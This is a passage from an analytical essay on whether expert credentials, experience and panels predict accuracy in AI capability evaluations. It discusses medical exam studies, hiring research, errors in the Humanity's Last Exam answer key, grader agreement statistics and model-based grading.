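This is the best evidence here for a credential, but the six people who set the answer key all had the wound-care qualification. Certified nurses might therefore match the key partly because they had learned the same conventions. The qualified clinicians also agreed with one another more than the others did (a kappa of 0.53 against 0.28), but either greater accuracy or shared training could explain this.

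Patient deaths offer a measure of doctors' performance that doesn't depend on an expert's answer key. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Each doctor had a score on the national certification examination and ratings from the end of their hospital training. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between their patients.

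Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. But patients whose doctors had high ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7% higher than patients whose doctors had low ratings, a difference well within the range of chance.

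The examination predicted patient survival better than the doctors' supervisors did, even though the supervisors had years to watch the doctors work. The effect is small in absolute terms. About 35 patients in 1,000 died within seven days, so an 8% reduction means roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. That matters a great deal across a country, but it would be a weak basis for choosing between two doctors.

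Supervisors judge trainees more accurately on skills they can observe. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* compared ratings of trainees' professionalism and communication with patients' opinions of the same doctors in their first year of independent practice. The better-rated doctors got better reviews. A supervisor can watch a trainee talk to a patient, but can't easily tell which deaths a better doctor would have prevented.

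Other research also links doctors' examination scores to patient deaths. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) studied 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. Patients whose doctor had scored one standard deviation higher on the US licensing examinations had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025) announced a study of more than 4,000 practising hospital doctors who took an open-book knowledge test. Patients of doctors in the top quarter had 8% fewer deaths within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. These deaths occurred in the two years before the test, so the study didn't test whether scores predict later deaths.

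Organisations that run the examinations were involved in all three studies. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, and the licensing study was part of a research programme at the National Board of Medical Examiners. These organisations have an interest in showing that their tests matter, although data on deaths are hard to manipulate.

The credentials that employers and patients can see more easily predicted patient outcomes less well. *Association between physician US News & World Report medical school ranking* (Tsugawa, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) found little or no relation between the ranking of a doctor's medical school and patient deaths or readmissions across 996,212 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US News medical school rankings have little effect on patient outcomes*. In Pennsylvania, patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower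 odds of dying than patients of American graduates with similar scores, so an organiser who favoured American degrees would have chosen badly.

The evidence on board certification is less clear. In the Pennsylvania data, certified doctors' patients had about 14% lower odds of dying, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier studies conflict, according to the review *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*. One study of heart attack patients found that certified doctors gave the recommended drugs more often but had no fewer deaths, while another found fewer deaths as well. Certification records only that a doctor passed, so it can separate doctors of nearly equal ability and hide large differences among those who passed. An AI evaluator who recruits certified specialists could ask for their exam scores, which cost nothing extra and are probably more informative.

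Some evidence also links academic standing to performance. *Neurosurgeon academic impact is associated with clinical outcomes after clipping* found an association between surgeons' research records and their patients' outcomes after operations on burst blood vessels in the brain. Perhaps research and practice overlap more in brain surgery than in general medicine.

### Evidence from hiring

Employers face a similar problem to evaluators, and psychologists have studied it for decades. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises how well common selection methods predict performance at work. The table adds an estimate for academic performance from another meta-analysis, *Making the grade?* (2024). The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two randomly chosen people, the one who scores higher on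 that measure also performs better, where 50% is no better than a coin toss.

| What the employer uses | Correlation with job performance | Chance of picking the better of two people |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Academic performance | 0.21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 52% |

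(The percentages come from the formula ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, which assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.)

Of the measures compared, years of experience predict the quality of judgment least well, though organisers often list them first when they describe a panel. Asking candidates to do part of the job works better, but it identifies the better of two people only about six times in ten, so a short entrance test won't settle who is competent.

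Sackett and colleagues estimate that work samples correlate with job performance at 0.33, well below the 0.54 in an influential 1998 summary, largely because they think earlier researchers over-adjusted their figures. Some specialists dispute this. But the 1998 summary put the correlation for years of experience at only 0.18, so work samples predict performance much better than experience does on either estimate.

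Relevant experience predicts job performance little better than experience in general. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples and found a correlation of 0.06 between earlier experience and performance in a new job. Counting only experience with similar tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation to 0.07. Experience predicted performance somewhat better among people who had only just started the job. Baseliners and graders are nearly always new to the task, so experience may matter more for them than the average suggests, though the finding about new starters rests on few studies.

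Job knowledge tests predict performance better when they are written for a particular job. In *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?*, Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of 0.30 between test scores and job performance. The correlation was 0.36 for tests written for one job but 0.21 for tests covering a whole occupation, no better than for academic performance. This is a reason for an evaluator to write a test about judging laboratory plans instead of buying a general biology examination.

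All these figures warrant caution, because most of the jobs involved have little in common with judging a virology plan, and "performance" usually means a supervisor's rating. The study of hospital doctors showed that supervisors can miss important differences. If their ratings are noisy, the correlations may understate how well a test predicts real skill, and researchers can only partly correct for that.

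### Political experts

The best-known evidence against experts comes from Philip Tetlock. Over about 20 years, he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics and had more than 12 years of experience on average. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that their specialities, years of experience and, for some, access to classified information made no difference to their accuracy. The Journal of Accountancy likens their record to random guessing.

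Tetlock's results are less damning than they seemed to some readers, who took them as a reason to ignore experts altogether. Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, a *Fortune* column, called the media "irresponsible fools" for reporting experts' forecasts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts did badly but other people did worse, and that simple statistical rules beat both. Expertise improved people's forecasts up to a point, after which more of it didn't help.

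Tetlock's choice of questions also mattered. Econlib (2005) objects that he asked about controversial matters rather than those on which a field has reached a solid consensus. An economist who can't forecast next year's growth may still be right about what rent controls do. Assessors of dangerous capabilities may ask a virologist both which cells a virus will grow in and whether a terrorist group would manage to grow it. By the same reasoning, she could be excellent on the first question and no better than a well-read amateur on the second.

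In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock emphasizes overconfidence, saying that political experts think they know many things they don't. He adds that his later tournaments showed that people can spot and develop forecasting talent. Credentials are little help in spotting it, according to Cooke, who writes in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

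### When everyone has a doctorate

Defenders of credentials can fairly object that some of this evidence comes from groups whose members all have the same credential. If every member of a panel has a doctorate, the correlation between having a doctorate and being right can't be calculated, and the panel's results don't show how people without doctorates would have done.

A study has what statisticians call range restriction when it covers a narrower range of people than the pool an organiser is choosing from. This happened in two of the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, where everyone had a relevant postgraduate qualification. The correlation between qualifications and peer ratings fell almost to zero there, because participants had no differences in qualification on which to base their ratings.

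The size of the effect depends on how much the selection reduces the spread. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those selected divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those selected is:

r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that selecting the top half of applicants by test score reduces the spread of scores to 60% of its original size. A correlation of 0.40 between the test and later performance would then drop to about 0.25 among the people selected, so a researcher who studied only those people would underestimate how well the test predicts performance.

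The medical studies have this problem, because doctors who failed the licensing examinations never treated patients unsupervised. Abulela and colleagues therefore think their figures understate how much the examination matters. Results from a panel of PhDs could likewise understate how much a doctorate matters. Even if those results are very uneven, they don't show that untrained people would have done as well.

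Range restriction can't explain why years of experience and publication counts predicted accuracy poorly. Workshop participants had between 0 and 50 years of relevant experience and between 0 and 270 publications. That range was wide enough to reveal a strong link between accuracy and reputation built on such careers, if there were one.

The same mathematics is also a reason not to rely on a degree. Sackett and colleagues show that selecting people on one trait hardly narrows their range on another unless the two are very closely related. If the correlation is 0.5 or lower, the selected group keeps at least 90% of the original spread on the second trait, unless the organiser takes fewer than about one applicant in ten. So even if doctorates correlated fairly strongly with skill at spotting errors in a protocol, a panel chosen by doctorate would vary in that skill nearly as much as its applicants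 did. This makes it less surprising that the twelve biologists who passed the same résumé check scored anything from zero to full marks on designing DNA fragments.

### Practice and feedback

Range restriction doesn't explain why experience seems to help in some professions and not others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed an explanation in 2009. Although Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment and Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds without knowing how, they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuitions under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that similar signs tend to be followed by similar results, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn what the signs mean.

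Weather forecasters predict similar events repeatedly, and Burgman and colleagues note that a forecaster puts her name to a prediction and finds out within days whether it was right. Tetlock's political experts had neither similar cases nor quick feedback to learn from. Wars and elections differ too much for the last one to teach much about the next, and by the time a long-range forecast has failed, its author has usually found a reason to consider it nearly right.

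The wound study fits this pattern. Clinicians can check a suspected skin cancer by sending tissue to a laboratory, but they rarely verify whether a wound is macerated. A nurse could misread wounds for 20 years without finding out. A course in which an instructor corrects her may teach her more than those 20 years did, which would explain why the qualification predicted accuracy but years of experience didn't.

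Feedback can quickly improve accuracy. In all six workshops, average accuracy improved after people saw and discussed one another's answers. In the frog biology group, several of the most experienced people improved substantially, which is why the correlation there changed from 0.19 to −0.47. They may have had the knowledge all along but misread the questions. An evaluator who collects a single private answer from each expert would miss such improvements, though discussion also makes it harder to tell who was right independently.

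Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another without noticing the difference, since both parts feel equally familiar. Confidence is therefore weak evidence of skill. Among the clinicians assessing wounds, each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale went with about 1.5 percentage points more accuracy, but in the Great Barrier Reef study confidence was almost useless for predicting accuracy.

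### Which AI assessment tasks reward experience

By these conditions, experience should be a reasonable guide for some tasks in AI assessment and a bad one for others.

| Task | Is it regular? | Do experts find out whether they were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a security hole in software | Yes | Yes, often within minutes |
| Spotting the error in a routine laboratory protocol | Mostly | Yes, within days or weeks, if they still do laboratory work |
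| Getting a model to ignore its safeguards | Until the developer changes the model | Yes, at once |
| Predicting the result of a new experiment | Partly | Yes, but after months |
| Writing questions with one correct answer | Mostly | Only if somebody checks the answer key and tells them |
| Judging a complete plan for making a dangerous pathogen | In its separate steps | No |
| Comparing a model's help with a world-leading specialist's | Unclear | No |
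| Estimating the chance of a catastrophe | No | No |

Security specialists have the best conditions for developing good judgment. An attack either gets into the system or it doesn't, so someone who has spent ten years trying has been corrected thousands of times. Their field also produces credentials that record results, such as a list of confirmed vulnerabilities, which is much closer to a test score than a job title is.

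Laboratory biologists come next, provided they still work in a laboratory. When a cloning experiment fails, they have a reason to look for the mistake the next day. A professor who last did laboratory work in 2009 has more years of experience than her postdoctoral researcher, but probably less recent practice at what a protocol review requires. Organisers who filter by experience would do better to ask how recently and how often a person has done the task than to count years since the doctorate.

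Red teamers can see immediately whether a model has answered a forbidden question, so practice should make them better at getting answers. But they usually can't see whether the answer would work in a laboratory. A red teamer could therefore become very good at extracting instructions from models while remaining poor at telling good instructions from bad ones, and her growing success at extracting them might make her overconfident in her ability to judge them.

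The judgments that most influence a release decision are mostly at the bottom of the table. Nobody carries out a model's plan for a pathogen, so an expert who has judged 50 such plans has had no more feedback on her accuracy than one who has judged none. An evaluator can still use her experience with the separate steps by splitting the plan into ones familiar to laboratories and asking her about each, though steps that work individually may fail in combination.

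Evaluators could also supply some of the missing feedback. An organisation that uses seed questions to accept or reject graders can tell them afterwards which questions they got wrong and why, and test them again later with new ones. This could help the graders it accepts to improve.

In the smallest fields there may be no test to give. Caley, O'Leary and colleagues (2013), in *What is an expert?*, studied this problem in coral reef taxonomy, where a group of species may have only one or two specialists in the world. They combined 18 signs of expertise, including the quality of a person's published descriptions, range of methods, grants and prizes, into a single score, with weights chosen by four senior taxonomists. This is fairer than counting papers, and it requires an organiser to state which credentials matter. The scores ranked seven invented careers, from a doctoral student to the world's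 best taxonomist, much as taxonomists would expect, but Caley and colleagues did not check them against anyone's accuracy. The participants in the six workshops also agreed on who the experts were, and their agreement did little to predict who would be right.

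## How often qualified experts err or disagree in AI evaluations

An AI assessment seldom depends on one person, because it uses a panel and a reviewed set of questions. Defenders of current practice could therefore be content with it even if reputation is a poor guide to who is right. Several groups have checked work of this kind, some by re-solving the questions in a well-known benchmark and others by having several experts grade the same answers.

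### Wrong answers in the answer key

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions from 2023, was an early attempt to have a second group of experts check the first group's work. Specialists who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field answered each question without seeing the official answer, and about a third of their answers didn't match it. The specialists later recognised some of these as their own mistakes, but a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the specialist or the official answer is wrong.

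Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, is bigger and harder. According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Scale AI says that in an early clean-up, the organisers removed questions that a web search could easily answer and replaced some of them. The clean-up made the test harder to cheat on but didn't check whether the answers were right.

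The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a check by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for biology. FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The article adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

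*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, several AI models tried each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were labelled "uncertain" because nobody could settle them.

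Many revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, so the 73% figure overstates how much of the test was wrong. The models' results give a better estimate. The table shows five of the seven models for which the audit lists scores.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after the audit | Questions with a changed statement or answer, before | The same questions, after |
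|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

On the questions without images, the only ones these scores cover, Gemini gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on those whose statement or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up 7.8 ÷ 29.9, or about 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So the auditors found a fault that could affect scores in roughly a quarter of these questions.

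This is at least consistent with FutureHouse's result. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues' reviewers marked 38.2% of answers as wrong. If biology questions failed that check at the average rate of 73%, about 28% of all biology answers were wrong.

One reason for caution about the audit is that Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models they tested, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals. A bigger one is that models helped to find the faults and suggest the repairs. Grok scored 43% on the changed questions after the audit, but the figures imply that it scored only about 24% on the questions the auditors left alone. The auditors may have drifted towards the answers that models tend to give, or the questions they left alone, which include the 689 uncertain ones, may still contain many wrong answers. The audit's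 text and table also give different gains for several models.

The question writers may have been wrong less often than the wrong keys in a quarter of the questions suggest. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected those that the models could answer, which removes a much larger share of the good questions than of the bad ones. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. If models can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those survive. Models will hardly ever match a wrong answer, so nearly all of the 50 bad questions survive too. About a fifth of the finished test is then wrong, even though the experts were right 95% of the time. Any evaluator who keeps only the questions that models fail will have this problem unless someone re-checks those questions.

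Some faults were plain errors. One chemistry question had no solution because the molecular masses it gave could not add up to the stated total. Other faults are more debatable. A computing question concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece, and asked how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The official answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips carry out the two models' calculations in slightly different ways. The auditors changed this to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. An engineer who ran the check would probably see a figure just under 100%, so the fault may lie in the wording of the question.

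The corrections left the seven models in the same order, except that they broke a tie between two of them. But corrections like these could change whether a model reaches a fixed score threshold, since they raised GPT-5.2's score by ten points. The audit also made models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (where 0 is perfect) fell from 63 to 28. The uncorrected test had penalised it for being confident in answers that were probably correct.

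HLE's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. Cutting 1,500 questions gave the makers a chance to drop the disputed ones. To rely on a score near a threshold, a reader would still need to know how many of the remaining answers a second expert had worked out independently.

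### Three psychiatrists and one scoring guide

People can at least check an answer key, but graders often have to judge quality, and in mental health there may be no later result to compare their judgments with.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to grade 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

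The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between graders and from noise. By the guideline they use, anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or above is excellent. Averaging over several graders raises reliability according to a standard formula, where r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders:

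reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The last column of the table uses this formula to work out how many psychiatrists would have to grade each reply to reach 0.75.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
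| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

These figures are very low for people who had the same certification, the same guide and a practice session. Evaluators are unlikely to hire 32 psychiatrists to grade each reply. The two factors about harm, which presumably matter most to a safety team, are among the least reliable.

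Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and found that each had a coherent approach. The first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient if it couldn't. The second cared whether the person would go on to seek help, so marked down replies that were safe but cold. The third emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and the third psychiatrist gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360.

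The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews make this plausible, but each philosophy had only one representative, so the study can't distinguish a shared philosophy from one person's habits. People can also come up with good reasons for their scores after giving them.

Some of the statistics are less striking than they sound. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the third gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. But the third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so about 157 would be expected in any 170. The agreement statistic for this factor was also below zero, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. That can happen when one grader is much stricter than another, and here the averages differed by 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

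The meaning of the harm scores is also unclear. According to the description of the scoring guide, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the discussion of the results, a high harm score means more danger. The third psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 on both harm factors, so of the three graders, this person found the replies either the most dangerous or the safest, depending on which description is right.

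Low agreement is an old problem in psychiatry. In trials of the current American diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians who assessed the same patients ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. The experts in the AI study had less information, since they saw one reply to one message and knew nothing else about the patient.

### Why one set of grades can look both good and bad

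Peer reviewers also judge work that has no answer key. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted, and in 2021 the figure was 50.6%. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's choices. The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but whether a borderline paper was accepted still depended heavily on luck.

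In one study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated the importance of the correct ones, and then judged the evidence for those that were important enough. On a combined measure of all three, the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2% and a reviewing agent based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

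These scientists often found fault with expert reviews written for leading journals. The comparison with the AI favors the AI, because it could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained 8.8. A reviewer who lists every small problem will have a lower average score than one who stops after the five best points.

Agreement statistics for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a criticism is correct, can be confusing when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two scientists each judge the same two sets of 100 criticisms. Each scientist calls 89 criticisms correct in the first set below and 50 in the second. They disagree about 14 criticisms in each set.

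| | Mostly correct criticisms | Evenly mixed criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 82 | 43 |
| They disagree | 14 | 14 |
| Both say incorrect | 4 | 43 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement assumed by Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Chance agreement assumed by Gwet's AC1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Gwet's AC1 uses the formula given earlier for Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. In the first set, chance agreement under kappa is 0.89² + 0.11² = 80%, so the observed 86% is only a small improvement. AC1 is based on the assumption that such a lopsided split means most of the criticisms were easy to judge and needed little guessing. Its formula for chance agreement with two categories gives 2 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 20%.

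A developer could therefore accurately describe the first set of grades as showing "poor" or "excellent" agreement. Agreement on the rare category is more useful. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 4 times in 11. That figure matters most if the task is to find the few dangerous answers among many harmless ones, and neither coefficient shows it. An evaluator should publish the whole table, which has only four numbers.

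*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper, describes how Forum AI turns its experts' standards into automatic graders. In one case it reports, two experts decided whether each news source was under state control. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.93 on one set of sources and 0.69 on another. The paper points out that state-controlled sources were rare in the second set, which makes the second figure less certain. The experts may have been equally careful both times.

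### What disagreement proves

Two experts can disagree because one has made a mistake, because the instructions are vague, or because they want different things from an answer. Of these, only a mistake is clearly a failure of competence.

If a question has one right answer, disagreement sets a minimum error rate, as it did for the people who classified research papers. For the two scientists in the example, the average error rate must be at least 7%. It could be much higher, because they may both be wrong about some of the 86 criticisms they agree on.

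The effect of vague instructions is easiest to see when the same people grade the same material on several questions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025), three communication experts rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. On one established scheme, their typical kappa (weighted so that small disagreements count for less) was 0.76 for whether the reply tried to explore the person's feelings, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of those feelings.

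Across all 21 questions in the study, experts generally agreed more when the question concerned something visible in the text, such as advice. Graders can point to a sentence that asks about someone's feelings, but they must each decide what counts as "communicates an understanding". The experts can't have become less competent from one question to the next, so evaluators who find low agreement should check the wording before they blame the graders.

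An evaluator could settle some of the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries by asking separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether a reply that does only the second is acceptable. The psychiatrists would presumably agree almost completely on the first two questions. They would probably still disagree on the third, because it depends on their view of what a chatbot owes to a person in distress, and even extensive work training them might not change that.

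Averaging hides this kind of disagreement. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2 because it lacks a disclaimer, the average of 3 matches neither standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the separate judgments. That is sensible, but a developer deciding whether to release a model eventually has to choose a standard. It could announce that a disclaimer is required and then have graders check for it.

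Forum AI's graders worked from written rules that had already settled many of the hard questions. For example, a model fails the neutrality test if it refuses a user's request for the case for one side. Two experts used these rules to judge whether AI answers on political subjects were neutral, which sounds at least as contentious as judging a reply about depression, and reached an alpha of 0.72. That figure largely reflects agreement about how to apply the rules, so it is not evidence that the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. Even with the rules, agreement on which way a biased answer leaned was 0.65, just under the company's own minimum of 0.67.

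Experts assessing dangerous capabilities can disagree because one of them is wrong or because the question is vague. Whether a plan for growing a virus would work is a question of fact, so if two virologists disagree about it, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can safely find out which. But when red teamers rate how much a model helped them, as the three chemists did for Mythos 5.1, much of the disagreement could come from vague wording. For example, they may differ on how much expertise a "knowledgeable specialist" has. Asking each red teamer to list the steps they could not have completed without the model would give a clearer answer than a number from 0 to 4.

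### Grading by model

If experts are inconsistent, slow and expensive, an evaluator may prefer to grade with a language model and use the experts only to check it. This is already common. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions, doctors write the marking criteria and a model grades each reply against them. OpenAI found that the model's grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched one another. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation. The results of OpenAI's experimental automatic grader matched theirs slightly less often than theirs matched each other.

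According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval with a panel of models as judges, and grades HealthBench with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Keeping an old grader makes scores comparable over time, but it means a weaker model grades much stronger ones.

In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Redpine tested whether a model answers medical questions better with access to the company's own library of research papers (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026). Each of the 179 questions had a list of two to four claims that a good answer should make. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each answer stated a claim, contradicted it or left it out. Three experts with doctorates then made the same judgments on two answers to each of 22 randomly chosen questions.

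The model's average kappa with each expert was 0.59, while the experts' average kappa with one another was 0.48. The model matched the experts' majority view on 90% of the claims that had one. It also agreed more closely with the experts on the overall score for each answer.

At first it seems odd that a model could agree with the experts more than they agree with each other, but simple arithmetic shows how it might happen. Suppose the judgments are yes-or-no, both answers are equally common, and everyone's mistakes are independent. If each expert is right with probability a and the model with probability m, then:

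kappa between two experts = (2a − 1)²

kappa between the model and an expert = (2a − 1) × (2m − 1)

A kappa of 0.48 between experts gives an expert accuracy of a = 0.85, and a kappa of 0.59 between the model and an expert then gives a model accuracy of m = 0.93. Two experts who are each wrong 15% of the time will often disagree, and a grader that makes fewer errors will agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. This is the strongest argument for model graders. They don't get tired, they apply the same standard to the first answer and the last, and anyone can run them again.

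One weakness of the calculation is that it measures how close the model comes to whatever the experts have in common. If the experts share a mistake, as the nine graders did in the earlier example, and the model has learned the same mistake from its training data, it will look 93% accurate while repeating it.

Before the experts started, Dorm and Vesterbacka decided to call the model an adequate grader only if the experts agreed well enough among themselves, with an alpha of at least 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way choice. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. The paper therefore gives no verdict on whether the model is adequate, and describes the result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". For all three experts, the model passed a popular test of whether a model agrees with an expert as well as the other experts do, but Dorm and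 Vesterbacka warn that this test becomes easier to pass the more the experts disagree.

The experts' agreement varied by subject, which a single overall figure would not have shown. Alpha ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims.

The noise also affected the main result. Based on the model grader's scores, access to Redpine's library raised the share of required claims that answers included by 10.0 percentage points. Correcting those scores with the experts' labels changed the estimate to 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The experts' labels supported the direction of the result, but their sample was too small to estimate its size precisely. Claude models also wrote the questions, answer keys and answers, so the grader may have shared their blind spots, although experts reviewed the questions and keys.

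The comparison in the empathy study favored its model more. The typical kappa was 0.60 between the model and the experts and 0.58 between experts. But Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one person's. A fourth expert compared with that median would probably also have shown higher agreement. Their more persuasive finding is that the model tended to disagree with the experts on the questions where they disagreed with one another, so an evaluator could use its agreement score to help spot badly worded questions.

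Forum AI adjusts its model graders to reproduce experts' decisions. On spotting unreliable sources, its grader reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI agents that wrote their own marking schemes. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that capable models can't replace expert guidance. But the two agents had not seen Forum AI's definition of an unreliable source, so they partly had to guess it. A fairer test would have given them the written standards without the experts' labels.

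This method is also the most open to the objection that a model grader copies its panel. Forum AI stops adjusting a grader when the grader agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving. A senior expert settles disputed cases, so the grader learns only that person's view of them. The white paper concedes that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another panel might have produced different targets.

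Using several models as graders helps less than using several people might. Kim and colleagues compared reviewers' criticisms of the same paper and found an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of humans. Three models that make the same criticisms will also tend to miss the same problems. Artificial Analysis uses judge models from three developers to reduce bias towards any one model family, but in its main test of office work only one of the three decides each check.

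An evaluator can test whether a model grader has learned the experts' mistakes by having the model and the experts grade the same laboratory plans, whose outcomes are already known. If both pass a plan that failed in the laboratory, their agreement about other plans deserves less trust. If the model rejects failed plans that the panel passed, the evaluator has a reason to prefer the model, and comparing its grades with the panel's opinions alone could not have provided that reason.

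## Whether a human baseline measures what experts can do

A human baseline can be misleading even if the evaluator has corrected the answer key and written a clear marking scheme. A good virologist may score badly because she had only ten minutes, couldn't work out the software, or got a question about a virus she has never handled. A participant who asks a chatbot may score well while knowing little virology.

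An ordinary effort may be a fairer comparison than the best anyone could manage, because people often work in a hurry and get bored. A report that makes this comparison should state that the model did better than some biologists did in 15 minutes.

### What organisers should disclose

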